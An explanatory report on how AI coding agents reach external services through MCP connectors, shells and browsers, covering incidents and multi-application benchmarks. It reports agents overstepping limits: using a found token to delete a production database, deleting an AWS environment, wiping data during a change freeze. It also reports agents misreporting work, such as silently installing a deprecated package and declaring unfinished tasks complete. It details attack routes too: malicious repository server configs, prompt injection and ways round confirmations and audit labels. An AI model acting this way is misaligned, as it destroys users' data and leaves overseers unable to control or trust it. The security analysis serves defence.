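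Crane also published the agent's explanation, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This account is consistent with the command it ran, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible answer from the text in its context window. One of the rules the agent admitted to breaking forbids destructive git commands, and read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a cloud disk.

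Abdelwahab answers that the API treated the request like one from any authenticated script. But he concedes that Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion and the API did not. The API documentation warned that the deletion was permanent, and a Railway employee quotes that warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum about data lost on 13 April. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), from 1 May, extends the 48-hour window to the API and gives the accident as the reason.

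Crane and Abdelwahab give conflicting accounts of whether a Railway token's access can be limited. Crane says every token is "effectively root" and can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. He says the right scope existed, but the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and Crane's token had the widest scope.

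If Abdelwahab's list is accurate, Crane is wrong about environments but seems to be right about operations, since none of these three types is limited to one kind of action. A token limited to staging would have prevented the accident. But a company's public web addresses normally belong to production, and a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production database. Even the narrowest suitable token might therefore not have prevented the deletion.

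### Access that nobody granted for the task

PocketOS is the clearest case so far of an agent extending its own access during a session. Crane gave the agent a task in staging, and it reached production without asking anyone. It needed no new tool, because its shell could already read files and send web requests.

The session arguably had this reach from the start, since the token was already on the machine. On that view, an accurate list of the session's reach would have to include every credential the shell can read and what each one permits. Crane could not have written such a list, because he didn't know his token could delete a volume.

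The accident also shows that a coding agent can have wide reach without MCP, since programmers were using curl to call web services long before the protocol existed.

An agent can cause this kind of damage without finding a stray token. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent on the development platform Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, had already declared a freeze on changes. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 5, confused a production database with a test one in July 2026, and backups restored only part of the data.

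### Amazon's Kiro and the operator's permissions

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, engineers allowed Kiro to make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected.

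Amazon attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected one service, a tool for analysing cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. In its statement, Amazon denies the Financial Times' claim of a second outage but doesn't address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

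Amazon also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI was a coincidence, since a person or any other tool could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made it, an agent did. *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, Amazon's own security advice, supports Gizmodo. It explains that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because companies rely on developers' judgement to prevent misuse. An agent with the same credentials acts at machine speed without that judgement. If this is right, a misconfigured role is more dangerous when an agent uses it, and "coincidence" is too strong a word for the AI's involvement.

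The evidence about Kiro is weaker than the evidence about PocketOS because the main allegations come from unnamed employees. According to these reports, Kiro had its operator's authority from the start, so unlike the PocketOS agent, it didn't have to find a credential. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production.

### Deleting one volume by three routes

An agent could now try to delete a Railway volume through an MCP tool, a command line or a logged-in browser. From the command line, it could run Railway's own program or call the API directly, as an agent did at PocketOS.

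| Route | What limits it | What the agent's transcript contains | Where a refusal can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's hosted MCP server | The tool list and the rights of the user's login; with OAuth, also the chosen workspaces and projects | Tool name and arguments | Host, user, MCP server, API |
| Railway's command-line program | The rights of the user's login | Shell command and output | Harness, confirmation prompt, two-factor check, API |
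| Direct API request | The token's scope | Shell command and output | Harness, API |
| Logged-in browser | The user's role on the website | Clicks and page contents, or the code that produced them | Harness, website |

According to Railway's documentation, the hosted MCP server has no tool for deleting a volume, but its railway-agent tool passes plain-language requests to Railway's own agent. Abdelwahab says Railway's agent only stages destructive changes for a user to review. However, the server also has an accept-deploy tool that commits staged changes, so a coding agent might be able to request a deletion with one tool and approve it with the other.

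This concern may be more than theoretical. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a Railway user, alfer-svg, describes having the dashboard agent stage a volume's removal and then deploying the change. The volume was not deleted, apparently because of a fault that also affected deletion through the API. Abdelwahab's claim that predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong, although a host that asks the user before each destructive call would make such a deletion much less likely.

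Railway also has a local MCP server with a remove_volume tool, which returns a preview and then requires the argument "confirm: true". The model writes the arguments, so it can supply the confirmation itself. The preview might still have helped at PocketOS if it had shown that the volume belonged to production. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists another server for Railway whose volume_delete tool requires only the volume's ID. MCP permits all of these designs, so the server's author determines how narrow the access is.

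Railway's command-line program asks for confirmation before it deletes a volume, but a "--yes" option skips this step. According to Railway's source code, the program requires an authentication code if the account uses two-factor authentication and nobody is at the keyboard. This is harder to bypass because the code is usually on a person's phone. The program also refuses to delete individual files from a volume when an AI agent runs it, but Railway's documentation doesn't mention a similar restriction on deleting the whole volume.

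An agent can avoid all of these checks by calling the API directly. When Railway (2026) let companies require two-factor authentication from their members, it exempted API tokens so that existing scripts would keep working. The main limit on what the agent can do is the token's scope. Since May, users have also had 48 hours to reverse a deletion.

An agent that controls the browser can delete a volume through Railway's dashboard and confirm the deletion itself. The dashboard has long asked for confirmation and allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway also emails the user a link to restore the volume. Crane wants confirmations that agents cannot complete, but an agent in a browser could easily complete his first example, typing the volume's name. He also suggests approval by text message, which would work better as long as the agent can't read the messages.

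Railway's records may not show which route the agent took. Railway's *Audit Logs* lists three types of actor: users, Railway staff and Railway's automated systems. It has no separate type for a customer's agent, so a deletion by any of these routes probably appears as the user's own. Railway keeps the log for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on its Pro plan and 18 months for enterprises. A customer on one of the cheapest plans who discovers a deletion after a long weekend could find that the log entry is gone and that it is too late to undo the deletion.

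### How AWS marks calls made through MCP

AWS can tell some of these routes apart. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* describes labels that AWS's hosted MCP servers attach to every request they pass on. A company can then write a rule that lets agents read stored files through MCP but not delete them. Agents cannot forge the labels because AWS adds them. The company can also use the labels to trace agents' actions in its logs.

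AWS's MCP servers include a tool that can execute any operation in the AWS API, and AWS puts the total at over 15,000 APIs. The server uses the customer's credentials and needs the same permissions as a direct call. An agent with this tool can therefore do nearly everything it could do with AWS's command-line program.

The labels are also missing when an agent uses the shell. Suppose a company blocks deletions through MCP. An agent that is refused when it tries to delete a file could then run the equivalent shell command with the developer's credentials. AWS would treat this as an ordinary request from the developer and allow it. The rule protects the files only if the shell's credentials also lack permission to delete them. AWS acknowledges that agents with a shell can bypass MCP servers, and recommends that companies build agents to use MCP where possible.

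### Browsers and desktop control

An agent can use a service through MCP or a command line only if the service has an interface designed for programs. Many services don't have one, or offer it only to large customers. A small supplier's ordering page, a local authority's permit form and an old payroll system may work only through a screen. An agent that can read a screen, click and type can in principle use these services the way people do. A browser gives it access to websites, and control of the desktop adds every other program on the computer.

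In March 2026, Anthropic released desktop control for Claude, which its employee Felix Rieseberg described as "the ability to use any app". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Rieseberg in his newsletter, adds that the agent has to be competent enough. Clicking through an unfamiliar program is harder for an agent than calling a function with two named parameters.

An agent can also work through a browser without finding a token. After a person logs in, the website usually stores a cookie in the browser that identifies them on later visits, and an agent using that browser inherits the login. The person has normally completed any two-factor check already. An API token can be limited to a single project, but on most websites a logged-in browser can do everything the person's account can. This often includes creating API tokens, so the agent could create one and use it from the shell.

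Mowshowitz warns against giving an agent a computer with the user's usual Chrome setup or an open email program. He suggests assuming that, after a prompt injection, the agent might do anything a stranger could do with the unlocked machine. He doesn't expect permission requests to prevent this. An approval prompt for a click is also harder to judge than one for an API call, because the user can't tell from "click the blue button" what the button does.

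A user can avoid much of this risk with a separate browser profile that has no saved logins. ChatGPT Work lets users type the password themselves, but that doesn't limit what the agent can do after the login.

### Command-line programs or MCP

Developers spent part of 2026 arguing about whether agents should use MCP servers or ordinary command-line programs. The case for the command line is mainly convenience. Command-line programs such as GitHub's gh save space in the context window, and an agent can combine programs in one command, for example to search a log and count the errors. Abdelwahab says that most coding agents can also use Railway's program without a long description.

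Supporters of MCP reply that models know much less about obscure services. Gospodarczyk (2026), in *I was wrong about MCPs*, describes an agent sending mail through a service called Resend. When the agent calls the API directly, it gets an error about a missing audience ID, and the user has to look the ID up. The MCP server's error message also suggests a tool that lists the IDs, so the agent can find the right one and send the mail. This is an illustration, not a test, and a well-written command-line program could give the same hint.

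Gospodarczyk thinks the debate makes little sense because MCP and the command line suit different uses. The command line is convenient for one developer whose agent already controls the whole machine. It is less convenient when an agent runs remotely or serves many people, since each person needs a separate login. Railway similarly recommends MCP for most agent work and its command-line program for tasks that depend on local files or settings.

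This seems a sensible way to choose an interface, but the choice doesn't determine how much an agent can do. Gospodarczyk's main example, Kody, is a personal assistant that works through an MCP server with only two tools. One searches for things Kody can do, and the other runs code that can use Kody's email, storage, scheduled jobs and connections to other services. This makes Kody much closer to a shell than to a connector for a single service.

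### Whether a connector narrows or widens access

The argument that connectors narrow access is strongest when a connector replaces a stored credential. Cody De Arkland writes on Railway's blog that a user connects an editor to the hosted MCP server by approving it in a browser and choosing which workspaces and projects it can reach. The user can revoke that access at any time, and there is no token on disk for another session to find. If Crane had managed his domains through a connection like this, he might never have created the token that the agent used.

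The server's author can also leave out dangerous actions. The first version of Railway's MCP server, which ran on the user's machine, had no destructive tools by design. A shell offers no similar guarantee, because deleting a command-line program doesn't remove any operations from the API it calls.

But these benefits depend on how the user connects. Railway's default setup now goes through its command-line program and reuses the login stored there, so the user never chooses particular projects. Shell commands can still use that login too. The hosted server does not accept project tokens because it requires a user's identity for billing and audit records, so a customer who wants to limit access to one project has to use the browser approval.

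Crane argues that connectors widen access. Railway had promoted its hosted MCP server on 23 April, the day before the accident, and he objects that it connects agents to the same authorization system that had just failed him. Part of the server's appeal is its easy setup, which De Arkland's instructions reduce to choosing an editor and copying a line of text. Abdelwahab says many of Railway's newer customers arrive through agents and have a much wider range of experience than the engineers the company designed its platform for. Some of these customers would probably never have written a script to call the API. An easy connector may therefore increase the number of sessions that can change a production system, even if it adds little to what an agent with a shell and a token could already reach.

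A connector can also supply the shell with new credentials. One of Railway's sample requests for its MCP server has the agent fetch a project's environment variables and save them to a file. These variables often include database passwords and keys for other services, and Railway's audit-log documentation describes them as sensitive. In a later session, an agent could find that file and log in to the database directly. If it erased the records but left the volume in place, Railway's 48-hour window would not help, because it applies to deleted volumes.

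## Connectors installed by agents and declared by repositories

Crane could decide whether to connect an agent to Railway's MCP server. In other sessions, the user decides only part of what the agent connects to. The user may ask for a connector and let the agent pick the software, the project may declare a connector in a file that the host reads when it starts, or the agent may add access that nobody requested. The evidence for these three cases is very uneven.

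### Package names from the model's training data

A developer who wants an agent to work with GitHub can tell it to set up a GitHub connector. The agent then has to name a package for the computer to download. GitHub maintains its own server, but Glow Labs documented a session in which the agent chose an old server that Anthropic had published as a reference for developers. That server's repository carries a notice that it will get no more security updates.

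Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions and saw agents choose deprecated MCP servers in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Claude Cowork and Claude's chat application. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data in 98% of the sessions studied, while the user asked for the old package by name in the other 2%.

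Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. Its 98% figure is the share of those sessions in which the server's name was attributed to training data, so it does not measure how often agents choose deprecated servers. If users asked for a connector in 10,000 sessions, the figure could be 98% whether agents picked a deprecated server in 100 of them or in 5,000. The attribution to training data is an inference, though a plausible one. Anthropic's reference servers were among the first for MCP, so early tutorials probably mention them often.

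A user who asks for a GitHub connector agrees to give the session access to GitHub, but doesn't knowingly choose whose code will hold the credential. The old server presumably also lacks the safeguards that GitHub has added to its own, such as lockdown mode. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the reference servers. The worst is in a server that operates a browser. An injected instruction can make that server run any command on the machine, although the developer approved only browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Help Net Security reports no known attacks.

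The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. One of them, server-github, had 185,239 in one week. At that rate it would have had about 13 million since July 2025, so either it accounts for most of the total or its downloads have grown. Neither number measures how often agents chose a package. Some people still install the packages from old tutorials. Many configurations also start a server with npx, a program that fetches a package from npm and runs it, so one decision can lead to many downloads.

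Telling the agent to check a package first is not a reliable remedy. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, describes a session in which the agent looked the package up on npm and got back "This package is deprecated." It installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

Cohen names four groups that could address the use of deprecated servers. Harness makers could block these servers or warn users about them, including servers already installed. Cohen says this works only if every harness does it, which seems too strong, since each harness that did so would protect its own users. Model makers could update the information in their models, but he considers that too expensive to be likely. New models will come out anyway, though the old tutorials will probably still be in their training data.

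Package owners could fix the flaws, which Cohen calls the only remedy that protects people who keep using these servers. They can't simply withdraw the packages, because npm allows removal only when a package has one owner, no other public package depends on it, and it was downloaded fewer than 300 times in the previous week. Finally, security companies can supply the outside check that many harnesses allow before an action. Cohen says this works today, but Glow has an interest in that claim because it sells software that controls what runs on employees' computers. Help Net Security's *Glow exits stealth with $180 million to secure the AI-enabled endpoint* (2026) describes Glow Labs as the company's research division.

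A check in the harness looks like the most practical of these, because an ordinary program can read a package's status on npm and act on it without relying on the model. It would still miss packages that their owners haven't marked as deprecated. When Glow Labs reported the browser server's flaw, the maintainers said only that they would look at marking that package.

### Servers that a repository declares

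A project can also bring its own connectors. Claude Code reads a file named .mcp.json in the project's folder, and Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have equivalents. Anthropic calls the entries in this file project-scoped, as opposed to the local and user-scoped entries that people keep in their own settings. An entry for a local server might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": {
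      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/tickets-server"]
    }
  }
}
```

Anyone who copies the repository gets the same ticket connector as the rest of the team. *MCP-Eco* counted 9,200 declarations of this general kind. But a local entry is a command that the host runs to start the server and learn what tools it offers. Anyone who can change the file can therefore choose a program that runs on a colleague's machine with the colleague's permissions.

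Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI prompt the user to confirm that they trust a folder when they first open it. Researchers and vendors disagree about what should happen if the project's MCP configuration file later changes. In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt found that Claude Code recorded only the server's name when a user approved a project's server. The user saw the full command at approval, but if someone later replaced the command and kept the name, Claude Code ran the new command without asking. Anthropic answered that anyone who can change the file, for instance through a merged pull request, already has significant trust within the project.

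Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), which Kev Breen published in August, describes a case in which a maintainer trusted their own repository months ago. A stranger opens a pull request, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch, a separate version of the code, to review it. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, it starts the server that the branch declares before the maintainer types anything. Nobody has merged the change, and the stranger has no role in the project.

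Anthropic told Breen that this was working as designed. In its view, trusting a folder covers whatever the user later brings into it, including other branches, and the trust prompt is not meant to protect against a malicious branch.

Breen saw no prompt when his branch added a server, but in the versions Belt tested, a server with a new name would have triggered one unless the user had approved all of the project's servers in advance. Their versions or settings may have differed. The security company Adversa AI reports that Claude Code lets a repository include the settings that enable its own servers, which could also have prevented the prompt.

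Anthropic's position has some merit, because developers already run code from repositories, and a malicious branch could also attack through its tests or build scripts. But a careful reviewer can read those before running them. In Breen's case, opening the tool meant to help with that review was enough to run the stranger's code.

Anthropic also compared its design to Workspace Trust in Visual Studio Code, which doesn't ask again about content that arrives later. It left out that the editor also makes users confirm their trust in an MCP server again after its configuration changes, according to documentation quoted in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Cursor once had the same weakness as Claude Code, approving servers by name alone, and released a fix 13 days after researchers reported it in 2025.

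Mindgard, a security vendor, reported the problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three declined to treat it as a bug. OpenAI objected that repeated prompts would lead to approval fatigue. Mindgard replied that these files rarely change, so users would seldom see a prompt. This seems right, and OpenAI has already accepted an extra prompt for hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex asks for a second review of a project's hooks but starts the project's local servers automatically once the user trusts the folder.

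Breen and Mindgard both propose that the harness store a fingerprint of the configuration files when the user grants trust, check the files against it at each start, and ask for trust again if they have changed. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes such a fingerprint but doesn't use it for this. Breen concedes that some users would click through the new prompt. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August release of Codex that blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories. That would not help Breen's maintainer, who had already trusted the repository.

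A trust prompt also needs a person to answer it. Companies often run Claude Code automatically on each new pull request, and Adversa AI says no trust prompt appears in those runs.

### Unchanged settings and changing code

A user who reads every change to these files can still miss changes to the software. James Lagermann, of the network-security company Corelight, studied a server whose configuration named one fixed release. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that within five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the packages it relies on. The launcher looked up the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server, and 23 of the 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library.

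In one week, the workstation's servers connected over 1,600 times to a total of 11 management systems, one of which was the firewall. Malicious code in any of their dependencies would have run with that access. In June 2026, a worm infected MCP-themed Python packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

Corelight then locked every package on five servers to a specific version. Over two weeks and 457 starts, none of the package lists changed. However, somebody has to keep locked packages current. When Corelight locked one server's packages, 40 of them were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those 40 mattered for security. Glow's deprecated servers have this problem permanently because nobody updates them.

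### OX Security and Anthropic on starting local servers

In April 2026 OX Security, which sells tools for finding software flaws, argued that the fault lies in MCP itself. To start a local server, Anthropic's SDKs run whatever command they receive, without checking that it starts an MCP server. OX noticed this in GPT Researcher, a program that let users supply the command for a server. Any command they supplied ran on the machine hosting the program, even when no server started and the user got an error, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

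OX Security says it ran commands on six companies' live services. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX asks for SDKs that accept only commands from an approved list or a manifest. Anthropic declined and told OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability," reasoning that the user can approve or refuse the change to the configuration file. LangChain, which makes the adapter that GPT Researcher used, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with local servers, and left developers responsible for securing them.

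Anthropic's answer works for a developer who adds a server to their own computer, because the developer intends to run a command. A list of approved commands would give limited protection there, since it would probably have to include npx, which can fetch and run almost anything. OX's table of vulnerabilities includes Upsonic, a product whose list of permitted commands an attacker could bypass through npx. OX's claim that one change to the SDKs would instantly protect everyone is therefore doubtful.

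But the answer doesn't work for a web service where a stranger supplies the command, because the person giving permission doesn't own the machine. Anthropic is right that the developers of these services made the mistake, but they made it often enough that a safer default in the SDKs would probably have prevented some of the damage.

OX's headline numbers deserve caution. The 200,000 vulnerable servers it claims are an upper limit, and its figure of 150 million counts downloads, not systems that an outsider can attack. Other security counts for MCP have also been unreliable. *Rethinking MCP Security* reports that automated scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but manual checks confirmed fewer than half of the alerts sampled.

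OX also submitted a malicious test server to 11 online catalogues of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. OX says none of the nine reviewed it and only GitHub's registry blocked it, which leaves one catalogue unexplained. This complicates the obvious response to Glow's findings, which is to have agents search a catalogue instead of relying on their training data. An agent that did so might find a maintained server, but it might also find one uploaded by an attacker.

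### Access that nobody requested

Glow's transcripts are good evidence that agents choose connectors when users ask for them, but they don't show how often agents choose badly. The tests of project files show that a repository can start a server its user never picked. The researchers ran those tests as demonstrations on their own machines, and the posts describe no theft from a real victim.

There is much less evidence of agents adding connectors unasked. In Glow's GitHub example, a person had requested the connector. Stein found that most new public MCP servers show signs of AI assistance, but people may have requested those too. The PocketOS agent did extend its own access unasked, but it used a credential it found on the machine and did not install anything.

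The closest case involving MCP comes from OX, which reports that injected text could make the code editor Windsurf run an attacker's command without any action by the user. Anthropic's reply about approving file changes suggests that the text does this by adding a server to the editor's settings. If so, an agent can gain a connector the user didn't ask for, though at an attacker's prompting. OX is inconsistent about which editors were vulnerable, naming only Windsurf in one place and both Windsurf and Cursor in another.

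A coding agent's basic design also allows it to add a connector without an attacker's involvement. An agent that can edit files can usually edit .mcp.json, and it might do so because another tool would make its task easier. Claude Code reads that file when a session starts, so the new connector might not become available until a later session, when the user has moved on to a different task.

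## How well agents complete tasks that span several applications

An agent can be connected to a service and still be bad at the work people do there. Benchmarks give the best evidence of competence, because every agent gets the same tasks and is scored on how many it finishes. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a demanding benchmark for work across connectors. It has 108 tasks and 604 tools across 32 applications, including Google Calendar, Notion, the business database Snowflake and the online-shop software WooCommerce. Most of the tools come from MCP servers, many of which the researchers had to repair or extend because they had bugs or lacked tools that the tasks needed.

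### How Toolathlon sets and marks a task

In one task, the user asks the agent to grade a programming assignment, which involves an inbox, a folder of files, a command line and Canvas, a course-management system. The students have emailed their work, some of them more than once. The agent has to find each student's latest submission, download the attached Python file and run it. It then looks up the student's ID in a local file and enters a grade of 10 in Canvas if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't.

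This would be easy with an almost empty inbox, so for 72 of the 108 tasks, a script fills the systems with realistic material before the agent starts, such as a Canvas course with dozens of students. A realistic Gmail inbox would require hundreds of Google accounts and a full reset before every run. The researchers therefore run open-source substitutes on their own machines, including an email server in place of Gmail and WooCommerce in place of Shopify.

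When the agent stops, a script written for that task compares the final state of the systems with the correct state. If the answer changes over time, as with train timetables, the script looks up the current answer. No language model judges the result, and there is no partial credit. This makes the scores easy to reproduce, but a script checks only what its author thought of, so an agent that grades every student correctly and also deletes an unrelated email might still pass.

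The conditions are easier than real work in that each task loads only the servers useful for it, always fewer than ten. The model therefore sees about 70 tools on average and never more than 128, compared with 232 in Willison's session. But the instructions are as vague as real requests often are, and the agent may not ask the user anything. In one task, it has to put the results of a security audit in a sheet called Week3 and work out the format from the sheets for Week1 and Week2.

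### A run that failed over missing images

Li and colleagues publish the record of a run by Claude Sonnet 4. The user had ten saved versions of a language model and wanted the most accurate one uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The upload had to include a README file with the model's results on 15 tests.

The agent first looked for the results but found no file names containing "result" or "accuracy". A search for "log" returned only folders such as "dialogue_generation" and "logical_reasoning", and the README had blanks where the results belonged. The agent concluded that it would have to run the tests itself and began with the first of the ten versions. Several tests returned errors because the researchers had planted small mistakes in the test code for the agent to find and fix.

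The agent eventually found the right version and uploaded it, but it left out the images displayed in the README. The run took 47 tool calls and counted as a failure.

Most people would probably be pleased with this result and add the images themselves in a minute, so the score understates how useful the agent is to someone who checks its work. It is a fairer measure of unsupervised work, where nobody would notice the missing images. The same model got everything right on another task, making 45 tool calls to match job applicants' CVs to open positions in Notion and email rejections to those who had applied for closed ones.

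### From 38.6% to 80.6% in nine months

When Toolathlon was released in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 38.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 30.6%. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. Both the 2025 and 2026 results are averages over three runs of every task, and the published percentages also show how consistent the models were.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, October 2025 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
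|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 38.6% | 80.6% |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 22 | 79 |
| Tasks solved in one or two runs | 34 | 15 |
| Tasks never solved | 52 | 14 |

The gain in consistency is at least as important as the gain in the average. Sonnet 4.5 solved 56 tasks at least once but only 22 of them every time, while Opus 5 solved 94 at least once and 79 every time. A benchmark resets its systems between runs, which undoes any damage from a failed attempt. In a real company, an agent that emails the wrong customers can't take the messages back before trying again.

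Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. Anthropic used Toolathlon-Verified, the final release from June 2026, for which people had reviewed the tasks, the correct answers and the checkers, so a few of the failures in 2025 may have been due to errors in the benchmark. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own harness, but this seems to have made little difference. Anthropic reports 79.9% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, while the benchmark's public leaderboard gives 76.2%. Anthropic attributes the gap to runs in which the benchmark's harness produced nothing, which the leaderboard counts as failures.

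The tasks and checkers have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them or on close imitations, and this is harder to rule out. Even so, a rise this large is unlikely to be mostly an artefact. Toolathlon can no longer separate the best Claude models, though, because Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 0.7 percentage points, less than one of the 108 tasks.

### The same model at 86% and at 26%

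*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Its prompts don't say which server or tool to use, so the agent has to choose from a list that includes plausible wrong ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 passed 85.8% of the tasks. The benchmark grades only the factual claims in the agent's final answer. It tests whether an agent can find and combine information from several services, but provides much less evidence about whether the agent can safely change anything in them.

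The tasks are also short, typically three to six tool calls. Scale, the data company that runs the leaderboard, changed the test in April 2026. It upgraded the model that judges the answers, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Scale then rescored all the listed models, so older published scores are not comparable with the current ones.

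AutomationBench, from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, gives a much lower figure. It puts the agent in a simulated company with 47 apps for sales, support, finance and other work. Given a single instruction, the agent must search for the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, follow the company's written policies and ignore planted distractions. The agent passes only if every required change is correct. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 26.0%, up from 17.0% for Opus 4.8.

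The same model completes about four-fifths of the tasks on Toolathlon but about a quarter on AutomationBench, though both test work across applications and check the final state. One likely reason is that Toolathlon gives the agent the right servers, while in AutomationBench the agent has to work out for itself where to look. The policy documents probably matter too, since an agent can do what the user asked and still break a rule it never read.

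The AutomationBench leaderboard also uses private tasks that no model can have seen in training. Results from a test of legal work suggest that this might be important. Opus 5 fully completed 23.6% of the public tasks in the Legal Agent Benchmark, but only 11.7% of those that the benchmark's developer, Harvey AI, had held back. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, a company considering giving an agent access to its customer records and finance system should probably expect a result closer to AutomationBench's, because its own rules and data will be just as unfamiliar to the model.

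### Work through the screen

An agent that works through the screen doesn't need a connector, but it is slower and takes many more steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests such agents on a desktop computer with ordinary programs and 31 websites that the researchers built for the test, including email, banking and team chat. Like Toolathlon, it has 108 tasks, but they are far longer. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average. About 65% of the tasks require at least two applications or services.

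In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a PDF guide to an outdated reimbursement website, finds the right amount among messy receipts, and traces the order through email and bank records. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier expense report. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The records can't resolve one inconsistency, so the agent has to ask the user, who is simulated by a program.

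Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint the agent meets, while full completion requires the whole task to be correct. In June 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks typically take a person about two minutes.

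The share of tasks that agents fully complete has since more than doubled. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 44.33% with its highest effort setting.

Anthropic reports a "first-attempt success rate" of 70.57% for Opus 5, which is 26 points above Snorkel AI's figure for the same model with the same limit of 500 steps. Because the gap is so large, Anthropic's figure is probably a partial score, despite the description. If so, it can't be compared with 20.6% or 44.33%.

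The score that matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work before it is final. If someone reviews an expense claim before it goes out, a draft that meets most of the checkpoints saves a lot of time. If the agent submits the claim alone with only the amount wrong, it still earns most of the partial credit, but the company pays the wrong sum.

### Coding agents in other occupations

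Most of these benchmarks run the model in a purpose-built harness. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is more useful for judging coding agents themselves, because many of its entries ran in the products that programmers use. Its 122 public tasks, drawn from 55 sub-industries, are long professional workflows with verifiable results.

Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code passed 43.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex passed 42.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% in a different harness. The top six models come from five companies (Google, Moonshot AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Tencent) and are within five percentage points of one another.

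The tasks come from many occupations, so a coding agent that passes more than 40% of them can do a good deal of work besides programming. But it also fails more than half, and the failures aren't always obvious. The leading entry passes 45.9% of tasks but has a partial score of 77.4%, so many failed tasks probably end in work that looks nearly finished.

### Where runs fail

Li and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 rarely chose a tool that doesn't exist. All the models made calls that returned errors, for instance because an argument was wrong or a file was missing. But models with more of these errors did not have clearly lower overall scores, and a model can learn how a tool works from an error message. Most models did succeed less often in runs with errors than in runs without them, although this may be partly because hard tasks cause both errors and failures.

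Most models did worse in runs that included a tool result too long to show the model in full, such as the source of a large web page, even though the tasks were often logically simple. Between about 15% and 35% of runs, depending on the model, included such a result.

Agents also lose track of how much there is to do. In one Toolathlon task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to review the work of more than ten developers and record every task in Notion. It made 91 entries instead of 116. In another, Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse the hit songs of each year of the 1940s. It finished 1940, told the user that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and declared the task complete after 66 turns. *MCP-Atlas* also reports strong models that made all the right tool calls and then stopped too early or combined the results wrongly.

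DeepSeek V3.1 failed a task that required it to update some pages on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face connector couldn't make changes, and the agent never used the command line to make them with an access token from a file the user had mentioned. In the accident at PocketOS, the agent did use a token from a file, though nobody had told it about that one. Training agents to succeed on tasks like DeepSeek's rewards them for getting around a connector's limits, and they may not always wait to be told which credentials they are allowed to use.

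The newer models in *OSWorld 2.0* handle individual clicks and commands well. They fail because they forget a condition the user stated, miss a message that arrives during the work, guess when they should ask, or don't check the result. They do worst when they have to find a fact that no instruction mentions, like the employee details in the old expense report.

### Twenty steps at 98%

People often use a calculation to explain why long tasks are hard. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For 300 steps, roughly the length of an OSWorld 2.0 task, the chance is 0.2%.

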